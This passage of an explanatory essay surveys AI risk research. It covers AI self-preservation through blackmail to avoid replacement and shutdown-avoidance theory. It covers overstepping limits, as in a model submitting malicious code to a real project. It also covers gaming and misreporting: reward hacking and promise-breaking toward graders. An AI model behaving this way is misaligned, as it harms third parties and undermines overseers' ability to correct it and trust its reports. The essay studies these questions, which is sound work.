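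They think the dilemma can be escaped. How sharply the two risks conflict depends on the technique and on who uses it, so it is an empirical question. They give particular weight to good governance and to methods that control what an AI can do. These methods may help because they do not rely on the good intentions of the person giving the orders.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a different reason to doubt that alignment can prevent misuse. Suppose a criminal asks one AI system to collect public information about a company's staff and another to write a friendly email to one of them. Each request might come from an honest marketing department. Only the criminal knows that both are parts of a fraud, so even a well-aligned model cannot reliably tell that it is helping with one. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they therefore recommend defences at the point of attack, such as email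 filters and safer browsers, which would also help against a misaligned system that attempted the same fraud.

Other policies reduce one risk but increase another. Restricting the most capable AI to a few people or organizations might help contain a system that nobody could control, but it would also concentrate power. Making AI widely available spreads that power and helps defenders, but it could mean releasing a dangerous system that nobody could recall. Kapoor and Narayanan would accept wider access because they think the more pressing risks come from people using AI for their own ends.

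Kapoor and Narayanan also think restricting access would fail. Governments have had some success limiting nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the leading models within months. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect. They reply that such restrictions fall on companies that have not caused the harm and deprive ordinary users of useful tools, and that governments sometimes impose them through emergency powers that avoid democratic debate.

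Misuse may well be the greater danger, particularly while AI systems are not much more capable than people. Davidson, for similar reasons, thought an extreme concentration of power much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. But a large risk of misuse does not reduce the risk from misaligned AI, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both severe. The two could even happen in sequence. An AI might be reliable enough to carry out a coup and still have aims that the coup's leader did not intend. By then it would be running the army and the police, and the people who might have corrected it would have lost their jobs.

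### The conditions each view denies

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly deny conditions (4) and (6). They think people can keep AI systems from gaining enough access to do great harm, and can stop the ones that misbehave. They also doubt condition (2), since they expect badly wrong aims to show up first in less important jobs. Their admissions after the summer of 2026 weaken their case against (4) and (6) more than their case against (2), because the case against (4) and (6) depends on companies taking precautions.

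According to the argument from human-like aims, either condition (2) is false, or an AI's aims will differ a little but people won't lose a great deal when it pursues them, so condition (3) is false. Condition (1) is also less alarming if AIs are like Grace's weak pseudo-agents, which pursue an aim only in familiar ways. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs may have different aims and the strength to fight for them, but argue that condition (3) need not follow if people offer a bargain in time and neither side becomes too strong to need it.

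Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not deny any of the six conditions. They argue that a catastrophe could happen without condition (2), because AI with exactly the intended aims could cause one on somebody's orders.

None of these views gives much reason to doubt condition (5), that many systems could fail or act at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a single agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They blame the concentration of power in one company more than the AI, which is partly why they want many different systems in use.

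## Do trained systems acquire aims their developers did not intend?

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a badly wrong aim to become apparent while a system is still doing unimportant work. Grace thinks trained systems might reproduce human values about as accurately as they reproduce faces. Both views give reasons to doubt condition (2), that systems will have unintended aims and that the difference will remain after testing. Whether systems acquire such aims depends on what training rewards, which often differs slightly from what developers want.

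### A judge who is sometimes wrong

In his Cold Takes essay on why AI might "aim" to defeat humanity, Holden Karnofsky imagines training a system by asking it questions and rewarding the answers he thinks are good. He had once argued in print that relations between men and women were bad before farming. Suppose he was wrong, and the system tells him so, with good evidence. He feels defensive and marks the answer as bad. The system then gives the opposite answer, and he marks that as good. He has unintentionally trained it to tell him what he already believes.

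Suppose a person judges 100 answers and is mistaken about 5 of them. A system that always answers honestly gets 95 approvals. A system that says whatever the judge will approve gets 100, because it tells the truth in the 95 cases where the judge is right and repeats the judge's mistake in the other 5. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores best, so it favours saying what the judge will approve over answering honestly, even though the two nearly always produce the same answer.

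The second rule does better only if the system can predict the judge's mistakes. If he presses the wrong button at random five times, both rules earn 95. If his mistakes follow from his opinions and the system can predict two of them, the second rule earns 97. A more capable system could predict more of them, so the incentive to be dishonest should grow as AI improves.

Karnofsky argues that a system could learn a complicated rule about its judge's psychology even though honesty scores almost as well. He says that honesty is not a simple rule either when questions call for judgement, and that employees often learn what pleases the boss. This is plausible for very capable systems, but he assumes that developers take no special precautions, and a system that began with a strong habit of honesty might need more than a five-point difference in score to lose it.

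One obvious precaution is an audit. Suppose a panel that never makes mistakes re-examines one answer in every 100. Over 10,000 answers the judge makes 500 mistakes, and the panel sees about 5 of them. Honesty now earns 9,505 approvals, and the other rule earns 9,995. The two rules would be equal if the system lost another 98 approvals for each deception the panel caught. A developer could set a penalty that high, but real panels also fail to notice some kinds of mistakes. Karnofsky objects that a capable system would learn to give answers that seem good to the panel.

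Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that an automated monitor can catch cheating early in training and miss it later, because penalising the cheating it catches leaves the model to learn the kinds the monitor misses. They propose letting the model learn from the detected cheating, but confining what it learns to a separate set of internal settings, which developers delete after training. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed.

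### A correct score and the wrong lesson

A system can also learn the wrong aim even when every reward it receives in training is correct. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles well, but it had learned to run to the right instead of to reach the coin.

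A system can learn an aim that fits every case in training but differs from the intended one in new cases, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of the disease.

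Developers can fix the coin problem by putting coins in many places during training, so that running to the right no longer reliably earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues think this fix may fail if the system has learned to do whatever earns a reward. Such a system would go to the coin wherever it was and score as well as one with the intended aim.

### Promises and the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and a program called the grader scores its attempts. A model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research (a group that tests AI systems for deception), distinguished between these aims by changing what a model believed about its grader.

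The researchers made two copies of the model and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. They did this instead of simply telling the model what the grader rewarded, because a capable model might treat such a statement as false or as part of a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at any cost and company leaders who insisted on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

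Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in the same course of reinforcement learning. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
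|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the late version did what it believed the grader would reward. When it believed that honesty would score well, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so an ordinary honesty test might have rated it more trustworthy. Before it learned anything from the documents, it already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In one run, the model recalled that the leaders treated broken promises as failures, but it worked out that the grader would run tests on the code and broke its promise without telling the user. The researchers chose that example for its clarity, but a second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report, showed a similar overall pattern.

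The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. The grader's influence grew during training, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. The model's choices changed much less when the documents instead described conflicts between users and company leaders, or between either of them and an invented European law. o3 therefore seems to have been becoming more responsive to its grader in particular, not just better at remembering documents. But the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and small or uncertain on others, and the researchers do not know why.

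To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a chosen party, then tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could. But for a model trained to please users, the method gave the wrong answer on three of four sets of tasks when it compared users with the grader. They blame that model's training more than the method. In another check, models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests responded more strongly to the grader's supposed preferences. In one of these models, the average effect of those preferences on a choice of programming style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

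The versions of o3 in the study had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the version OpenAI released. The method also cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to get something else.

The result may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This does not refute the finding about o3, since the two models differ in many ways, but it shows that some models can go through this kind of training without becoming measurably more focused on satisfying their graders.

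### Why varied training could make this worse

Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can be rewarded up to 1,000 times, and so can the general approach of working out what the grader will reward. If the same 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be rewarded at most 10 times, but the general approach can still be rewarded 1,000 times. Varied training would therefore strengthen the general approach far more than any of the tricks.

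The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. In the model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks must be. The author presents this as a hypothesis about real systems.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to make such arguments more rigorous. It offers a mathematical way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked the method against actual training runs.

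Varied training is the standard cure for an agent that runs to the right instead of finding the coin. If it does favour reasoning about reward, however, it may also encourage an agent to look for whatever its grader rewards. Doing what the developers want also works across varied training, so variety alone does not determine which of the two strategies a system will learn. The two earn different rewards when the grader is wrong, as in Karnofsky's example.

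### Blackmail in a fictional company

Before these experiments, the most widely discussed evidence came from Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). It gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Without being asked, models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

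Critics objected that the scenario gave the model an ideal secret to exploit and few other ways to avoid being replaced. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, in which characters usually use such secrets, so the model might have been continuing a familiar plot. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind call the scenario "highly contrived". A contrived test can still show that a model is capable of something its developers would never want, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would do it in a real office.

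Developers often train a model to imitate example answers, many of them written by another model, the "teacher". In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced blackmail by one version of Google's Gemini largely to its teacher. They found small sets of questions for which getting the answers from a different teacher removed the blackmail, but leaving the questions out of training did not.

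This weakens one reading of the blackmail results, that each model worked out for itself that threats would serve its aims. At least some of the behaviour seems to have passed from one model to another, along with a tendency to be confused about today's date. But it also raises doubts about developers' control over what they build, because they can filter out the examples that show bad behaviour and still end up with a model that behaves badly. Engels and Nanda could not identify exactly which features of the remaining data were responsible.

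### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, an AI model targeted a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, of how well models could hack. The exercise required the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

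In the worst case AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. Its first report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, left open how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people.

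Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model relies on a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not affect anybody. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful and whether the exercise allowed it.

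With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when they also added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. In practice, such a ban would often come in the user's instructions instead, where it might have more effect.

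Several other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm someone. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it a possible explanation that training taught the models to answer questions about right and wrong but carried over less well to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without knowing more about how the companies had trained the models.

Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was not real. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI programming assistants, but a person who used such assistants would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was completing the assigned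 task. Their list may be biased, because reviewers who know that a person is real may be slower to notice a bad argument for the truth. But the model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it went further with the task, although the evidence did not justify the change.

The researchers then built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while none of the other six did so in more than 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fake. Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they more often suspected that someone was testing their behaviour. When Mythos 5 held back, its usual reason was a practical obstacle rather than the harm the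 attack might do.

In some other cases, people had misled the model much more directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but somebody had set it up wrongly. Those incidents look more like mistakes, since better information might have prevented them. In the AISI replays, better information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions.

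Nothing in the institute's findings suggests that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt the maintainer. People had given it the aim of retrieving the data, and it pursued that aim without the limits they expected, which is indifference rather than hostility. An explicit ban stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, so the aim did not override everything.

### Wrong aims or a mess of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Hot Mess of AI* that an AI that fails may be pursuing the wrong aim, or it may be a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no aim at all. They measured how much of a model's error was of each kind by giving it the same task many times, usually at least 30.

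Their method uses a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Imagine a clock that is always ten minutes slow, and another that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first clock's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first clock scores 0 and the second scores 1.

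Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the less consistent its errors were. This could have been because hard tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were less consistent, although they succeeded about as often.

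Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that capable AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong aim consistently. They think this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important relative to other alignment work.

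Incoherence would make a takeover harder, but the measure is weaker evidence about aims than it may appear. A wrong answer to a science question usually shows that a model lacks knowledge, whatever its aims. Error-incoherence is also only the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose one model has an error of 20, half of it variance, and a better model has an error of 4, three quarters of it variance. The second model is more incoherent by this measure, but its consistent error is only 1, compared with 10 for the first. If total error did not fall, a rising share of variance would mean more accidents.

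Actions can also vary a great deal while serving one aim. A burglar may try the front door on Monday and a window on Tuesday, both times to get inside. Mythos 5 left the bounds of its exercise in 9 of the 43 original runs, but once it was about to attack, it carried on in every replay that lacked an explicit ban, and its bad arguments all favoured finishing the task. Its behaviour at that stage of that task looks more like bias than variance, although the original runs by themselves might suggest occasional erratic behaviour.

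There is weaker evidence that a model keeps the same aim in different situations. If one aim controlled everything Mythos 5 did, it would be hard to explain why it so readily admitted that the attack was wrong when asked. It might have had no reason to hide this, since its answers did not affect the task. Or it might have learned one set of habits for answering questions and another for completing exercises. Højmark and colleagues likewise think a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. These experiments also tested models on separate tasks, so they do not show whether any model would pursue an unintended aim for months.

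### How to tell them apart

Repeating a task shows whether a failure is consistent, but a consistent failure might still be only a habit. A better test changes the circumstances so that an aim and a habit would lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues did this by changing what o3 believed about its grader. o3's errors closely followed the grader's supposed preferences, which we should not expect if they were random or came only from a habit of breaking promises.

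Researchers can also look for the aim inside a model. Højmark and colleagues describe work in which Anthropic interfered with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its score in training. This is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced its choice. In about 5 per cent of the training runs sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, an internal monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the model never mentioned one.

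A similar test would work on the hospital agent that learned to keep nurses' reports of shortages low. Suppose the hospital stops counting reports and uses scanners in the storerooms instead, and the agent knows this. If the agent aims for a low count, it should stop reassuring the nurses and try to fool the scanners. If it has only a habit, it will keep reassuring the nurses even though this no longer helps its score. If its errors are incoherent, shortages will turn up in different wards each time, regardless of how the hospital counts them.

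The hospital would need a different remedy in each case. It could train away the habit once it noticed the messages, and catch many of the scattered errors by having several copies of the agent check each order. An agent that aimed for a low count would be harder to correct, because it would adapt to each new way of counting.

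## Does an unintended aim lead a system to seek power?

Suppose the hospital's ordering agent does aim to keep the count of reported shortages low. So far it has misled nurses and moved stock between wards. It could do far more to keep the count low if it controlled the reporting system, or if nobody could switch it off. Whether it would seek that power matters because a takeover requires power-seeking, although a breakdown does not.

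In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that he expected almost any advanced AI to have "drives" to protect itself, keep its aims unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts it. A system can have a drive in this sense without feeling any urge.

The usual statement of instrumental convergence comes from Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that some things raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent whose task is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. An agent that aims to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from changing that aim, because it would make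 fewer paperclips if they did. Money, information and computing power are useful to both agents, and all three are forms of power.

### Would an agent rob a bank?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's sentence and argues that the case for catastrophe needs a third:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different aims.
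2. Many agents will pursue power.
3. Many agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

The usefulness of power does not show that an AI would do anything to get it. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek permanent control over humanity, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing. Anyone who argues that an AI would seek such control has to show that it would care so little about the consequences that it would be willing to disempower humanity.

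An unintended aim is not enough to show that a system will seek power. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad thinks a dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to people losing power, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed their loss. The known examples of misalignment are much milder and often involve very simple systems. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

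Thorstad also doubts that a capable language model would make a much larger mistake of this kind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused on the grounds that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives.

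That answer shows that GPT-4o understood the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of what GPT-4o would do during a long task. Claude Mythos 5 usually recognised, when asked, that its attack on a software project would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway. Still, Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and its conduct was much closer to robbing a bank than to seeking control of the world.

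People who accept the argument from power-seeking can reply that Thorstad's scruples may be hard to train into a machine. Christian Tarsney (2025) sets out the reasoning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Intelligence does not guarantee any particular values, so a very capable system need not dislike power. Developers would have to instil that dislike, and they may find it hard to be confident that they have succeeded until the system has a real opportunity to take power. On this view, the risk is worrying even if any given AI is unlikely to seize control, because nobody can rule it out.

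Tarsney does not say how much weight this argument deserves, because he thinks it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard. Thorstad's appeal to human restraint is also disputable, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many people would take control of humanity if they could do it safely. Hardly anyone has ever had the chance, so there is little historical evidence either way.

### Four outcomes and an off switch

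Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version published 2021).

A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows what the agent values, so suppose it assigns the four outcomes values drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. If staying on kept *n* outcomes open, the probability that staying on is best would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 outcomes.

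The theorem does not require random draws. Four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" aims favour staying on, they mean a majority of such rearrangements, whatever the original values were.

The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible aims. If each value in the example is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that accepts shutdown gets 1/2 on average, while one that stays on and takes the best of three gets 3/4. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power by this measure.

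Turner and colleagues extend this kind of counting to long sequences of choices, including choices with uncertain results. They prove that an agent maximising its average reward over an unlimited future will usually avoid a shutdown state it can never leave, provided that it could settle in several other states. For example, if the video game Pac-Man kept its rules but had arbitrary rewards in place of the score, most choices of reward would still make it best for the player not to run straight into a ghost. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no such general tendency.

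The theorem does not make shutdown especially unattractive. In the example, each of the other three outcomes also has only a 1/4 chance of being best, so the agent is as likely to avoid any one of them as it is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a robot will tend not to spend eternity standing in one particular spot in a room.

They also do not prove that an agent would harm people to stay switched on. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. Their proof covers only agents that always choose perfectly, in a fully observable world with a finite number of states.

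### Why training is not a random draw

Developers do not choose an AI's aims at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks the difference between training and random choice undermines the argument. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of value assignments that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

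Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the outcomes are divided up. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown outcome in the example with seven harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep forever in seven different ways. There are now ten outcomes, and staying on to choose among the original three is best with a probability of only 3/10. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep, and engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sensible agent would probably see little difference between the seven ways of counting sheep and being switched off. If so, the number of outcomes was already a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example.

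This is a strong objection to treating 3/4, or any similar figure, as the probability that a real AI would resist shutdown. It weakens the informal argument less, because an agent that can still advance its aim usually loses something when people switch it off, however we count the outcomes.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring the theorem closer to real training. They count only the aims that are compatible with how an agent was trained, then put the agent in a new situation where it can avoid shutdown. Under several simplifying assumptions, *n*/(*n* + 1) of those aims lead it to avoid shutdown, where *n* is roughly the number of other states in which it could settle. With three such states, the proportion is again 3/4. This partly answers Thorstad, because the count excludes the many aims that training has ruled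 out. But treating this proportion as a probability still assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any of the remaining aims, whereas developers hope it is much more likely to produce the one they intended.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a later theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli applies to a wider class of decision-makers. This theorem also describes a tendency across possible aims, so it cannot establish what any particular agent will do. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's most advanced systems treat shutdown as a loss. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not generally optimise reward, so a theorem about agents that maximise it may describe them badly. The growing influence of o3's grader on the model's choices suggests that some training may nevertheless push systems towards maximising reward.

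The behaviour of real agents is more informative than any of these counts. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, they also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the incident, said the agents often had no specific plan for using it to cheat, but reasoned that it was a generic capability that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence much as Omohundro described it, in systems that nobody had told to acquire resources. It supports the claim that some agents will pursue power. However, the agents were still working on a set of test problems, and wanting a better connection is very different from wanting control of humanity.

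### The price of power

Tarsney offers a more general proof that makes no assumptions about an agent's final aims. He measures power by the range of results an agent could bring about, including how likely it could make each one. Suppose an agent can choose a budget of £1 million or £2 million, with all else equal. With the larger budget it could do everything it could with the smaller one, because it could leave the rest unspent. An agent with randomly chosen aims is therefore more likely to take the larger budget. If the extra money improved its prospects whatever it wanted, it would almost certainly take the money, and would even run some risk to get it.

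The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, commenting on a similar definition, objects that such results are nearly true by definition, because an ability that requires no sacrifice can never be a disadvantage. Tarsney answers that his results still have consequences, such as a willingness to take risks, and that they apply to staying in operation and gathering information as well as to money.

He accepts that real choices are rarely so simple. Asking for £2 million might, for example, bring in an auditor. The agent could then buy more but conceal less, so neither choice would let it do everything the other would. Its preference would depend on what it was trying to achieve. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that works for agents with unknown aims can rank every pair of options.

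He argues that the theory should predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent in complete control could still do nearly everything it could have done otherwise, so it would give up very little by taking control.

A single human-level system will seldom have such an opportunity. If the hospital agent tried to take over the reporting system, somebody would probably notice and replace it, and it would lose its low count. It might do better to leave the reporting system alone. It would risk less if it already ran every hospital and nobody remembered how to manage without it. The case for expecting AI to seek power therefore gets stronger as people hand over more control, because each further step is less risky for the AI. Contracts that gave AI systems something to lose would make those steps riskier for the AI again, at least for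 a time.

### Aims that are almost right

Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine how much harm an agent could do by pursuing an aim that is nearly right. Neither assumes that the agent seeks power.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) describes an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its developers reward it for having few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment cuts the power when a sensor reading exceeds a set limit. The AI therefore raises the limits to reduce outages, and alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The developers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

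Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to the AI's competence. An untrained humanoid robot will fall over and lie on the floor, but a superintelligent one with an arbitrary aim might rearrange the whole world. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold, which can be no higher than the value of what people had before they used the AI. This category is much broader than mass death or lasting disempowerment.

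Their main theorem concerns how much information developers would have to provide to give such an agent a safe objective. Roughly:

information needed ≥ information that identifies one safe outcome ÷ chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome

The division is needed because developers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, they need to list about a million safe ones. For the software agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test results. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that developers might need to describe millions or billions.

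The size of these figures matters, because if 20 bits were enough to identify a safe outcome, a million such outcomes would require at most 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. The large estimate depends on assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that an agent that learns how bad one blackout would be learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups with the same value, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later research. Modern AI constantly generalises from examples, which is why Grace expected it to learn human values as well as it learned faces. To the extent that she is right, developers would need to provide far less information.

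The theorem makes two other demanding assumptions. The first is that the objective stays fixed, so the theorem does not cover a system whose developers keep correcting its aims while it works. The second is that the agent understands its environment well enough to find the best possible plan. Many real systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximise anything afterwards. Marklund and colleagues consider it an open question when such systems are safe.

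They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Even when developers can provide very little information about what they want, there is, under a mild condition, some objective and some limit on the agent's capabilities that would leave people better off than they were without the agent. An agent can therefore be too capable for its objective. The law does not establish whether human-level AI would exceed that limit, and the answer would probably differ between tasks.

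In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (August 2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues asked whether an AI's values could closely match human ones and still be disastrous. They imagined researchers who can guarantee such a match and who then release the AI to change the world with ever-increasing power.

In the simplest example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, and turning only the first at 0.4. If both trains turn, they crash, which people value at 0. The agent agrees about the first three arrangements but values the crash at 1, so it will choose the crash.

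A larger railway makes the problem harder to detect. Twenty switches have just over a million possible settings, and the agent could agree with people about all but one of those settings and still cause a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state of the world perfect, a test that permits any disagreement can let through an agent like this. They find the same problem when states of the world vary continuously, because an agent's values can match human ones almost everywhere and still have a narrow peak at the worst possible state.

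Even making the agent care about everything people care about may not help. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues point out that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that such proxies are likely. They consider the narrow peak in their proof unnatural. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need to know which values training tends to produce, and their model does not include this.

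Their proofs also describe what happens as an agent's power to optimise grows without limit. A human-level agent might never find the worst arrangement, or might be unable to bring it about. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that stop short of the optimum, such as a "quantilizer", which picks from a top share of its options instead of always taking the best one. If the agent with twenty switches picked at random from the 1 per cent of arrangements it rates highest, it would no longer choose the crash every time, but it would still do so about once in 10,000 decisions, which is far too often for a railway.

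Both papers support MIRI's view that a very powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong aim could be disastrous, but neither shows that an agent of human ability would be. Their most practical implication may be that developers should limit how hard an AI pursues its aim, because they are unlikely to describe that aim perfectly.

### Six probabilities

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the overall danger. He divided the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the premises before it were true.

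| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power would help it, and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
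| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
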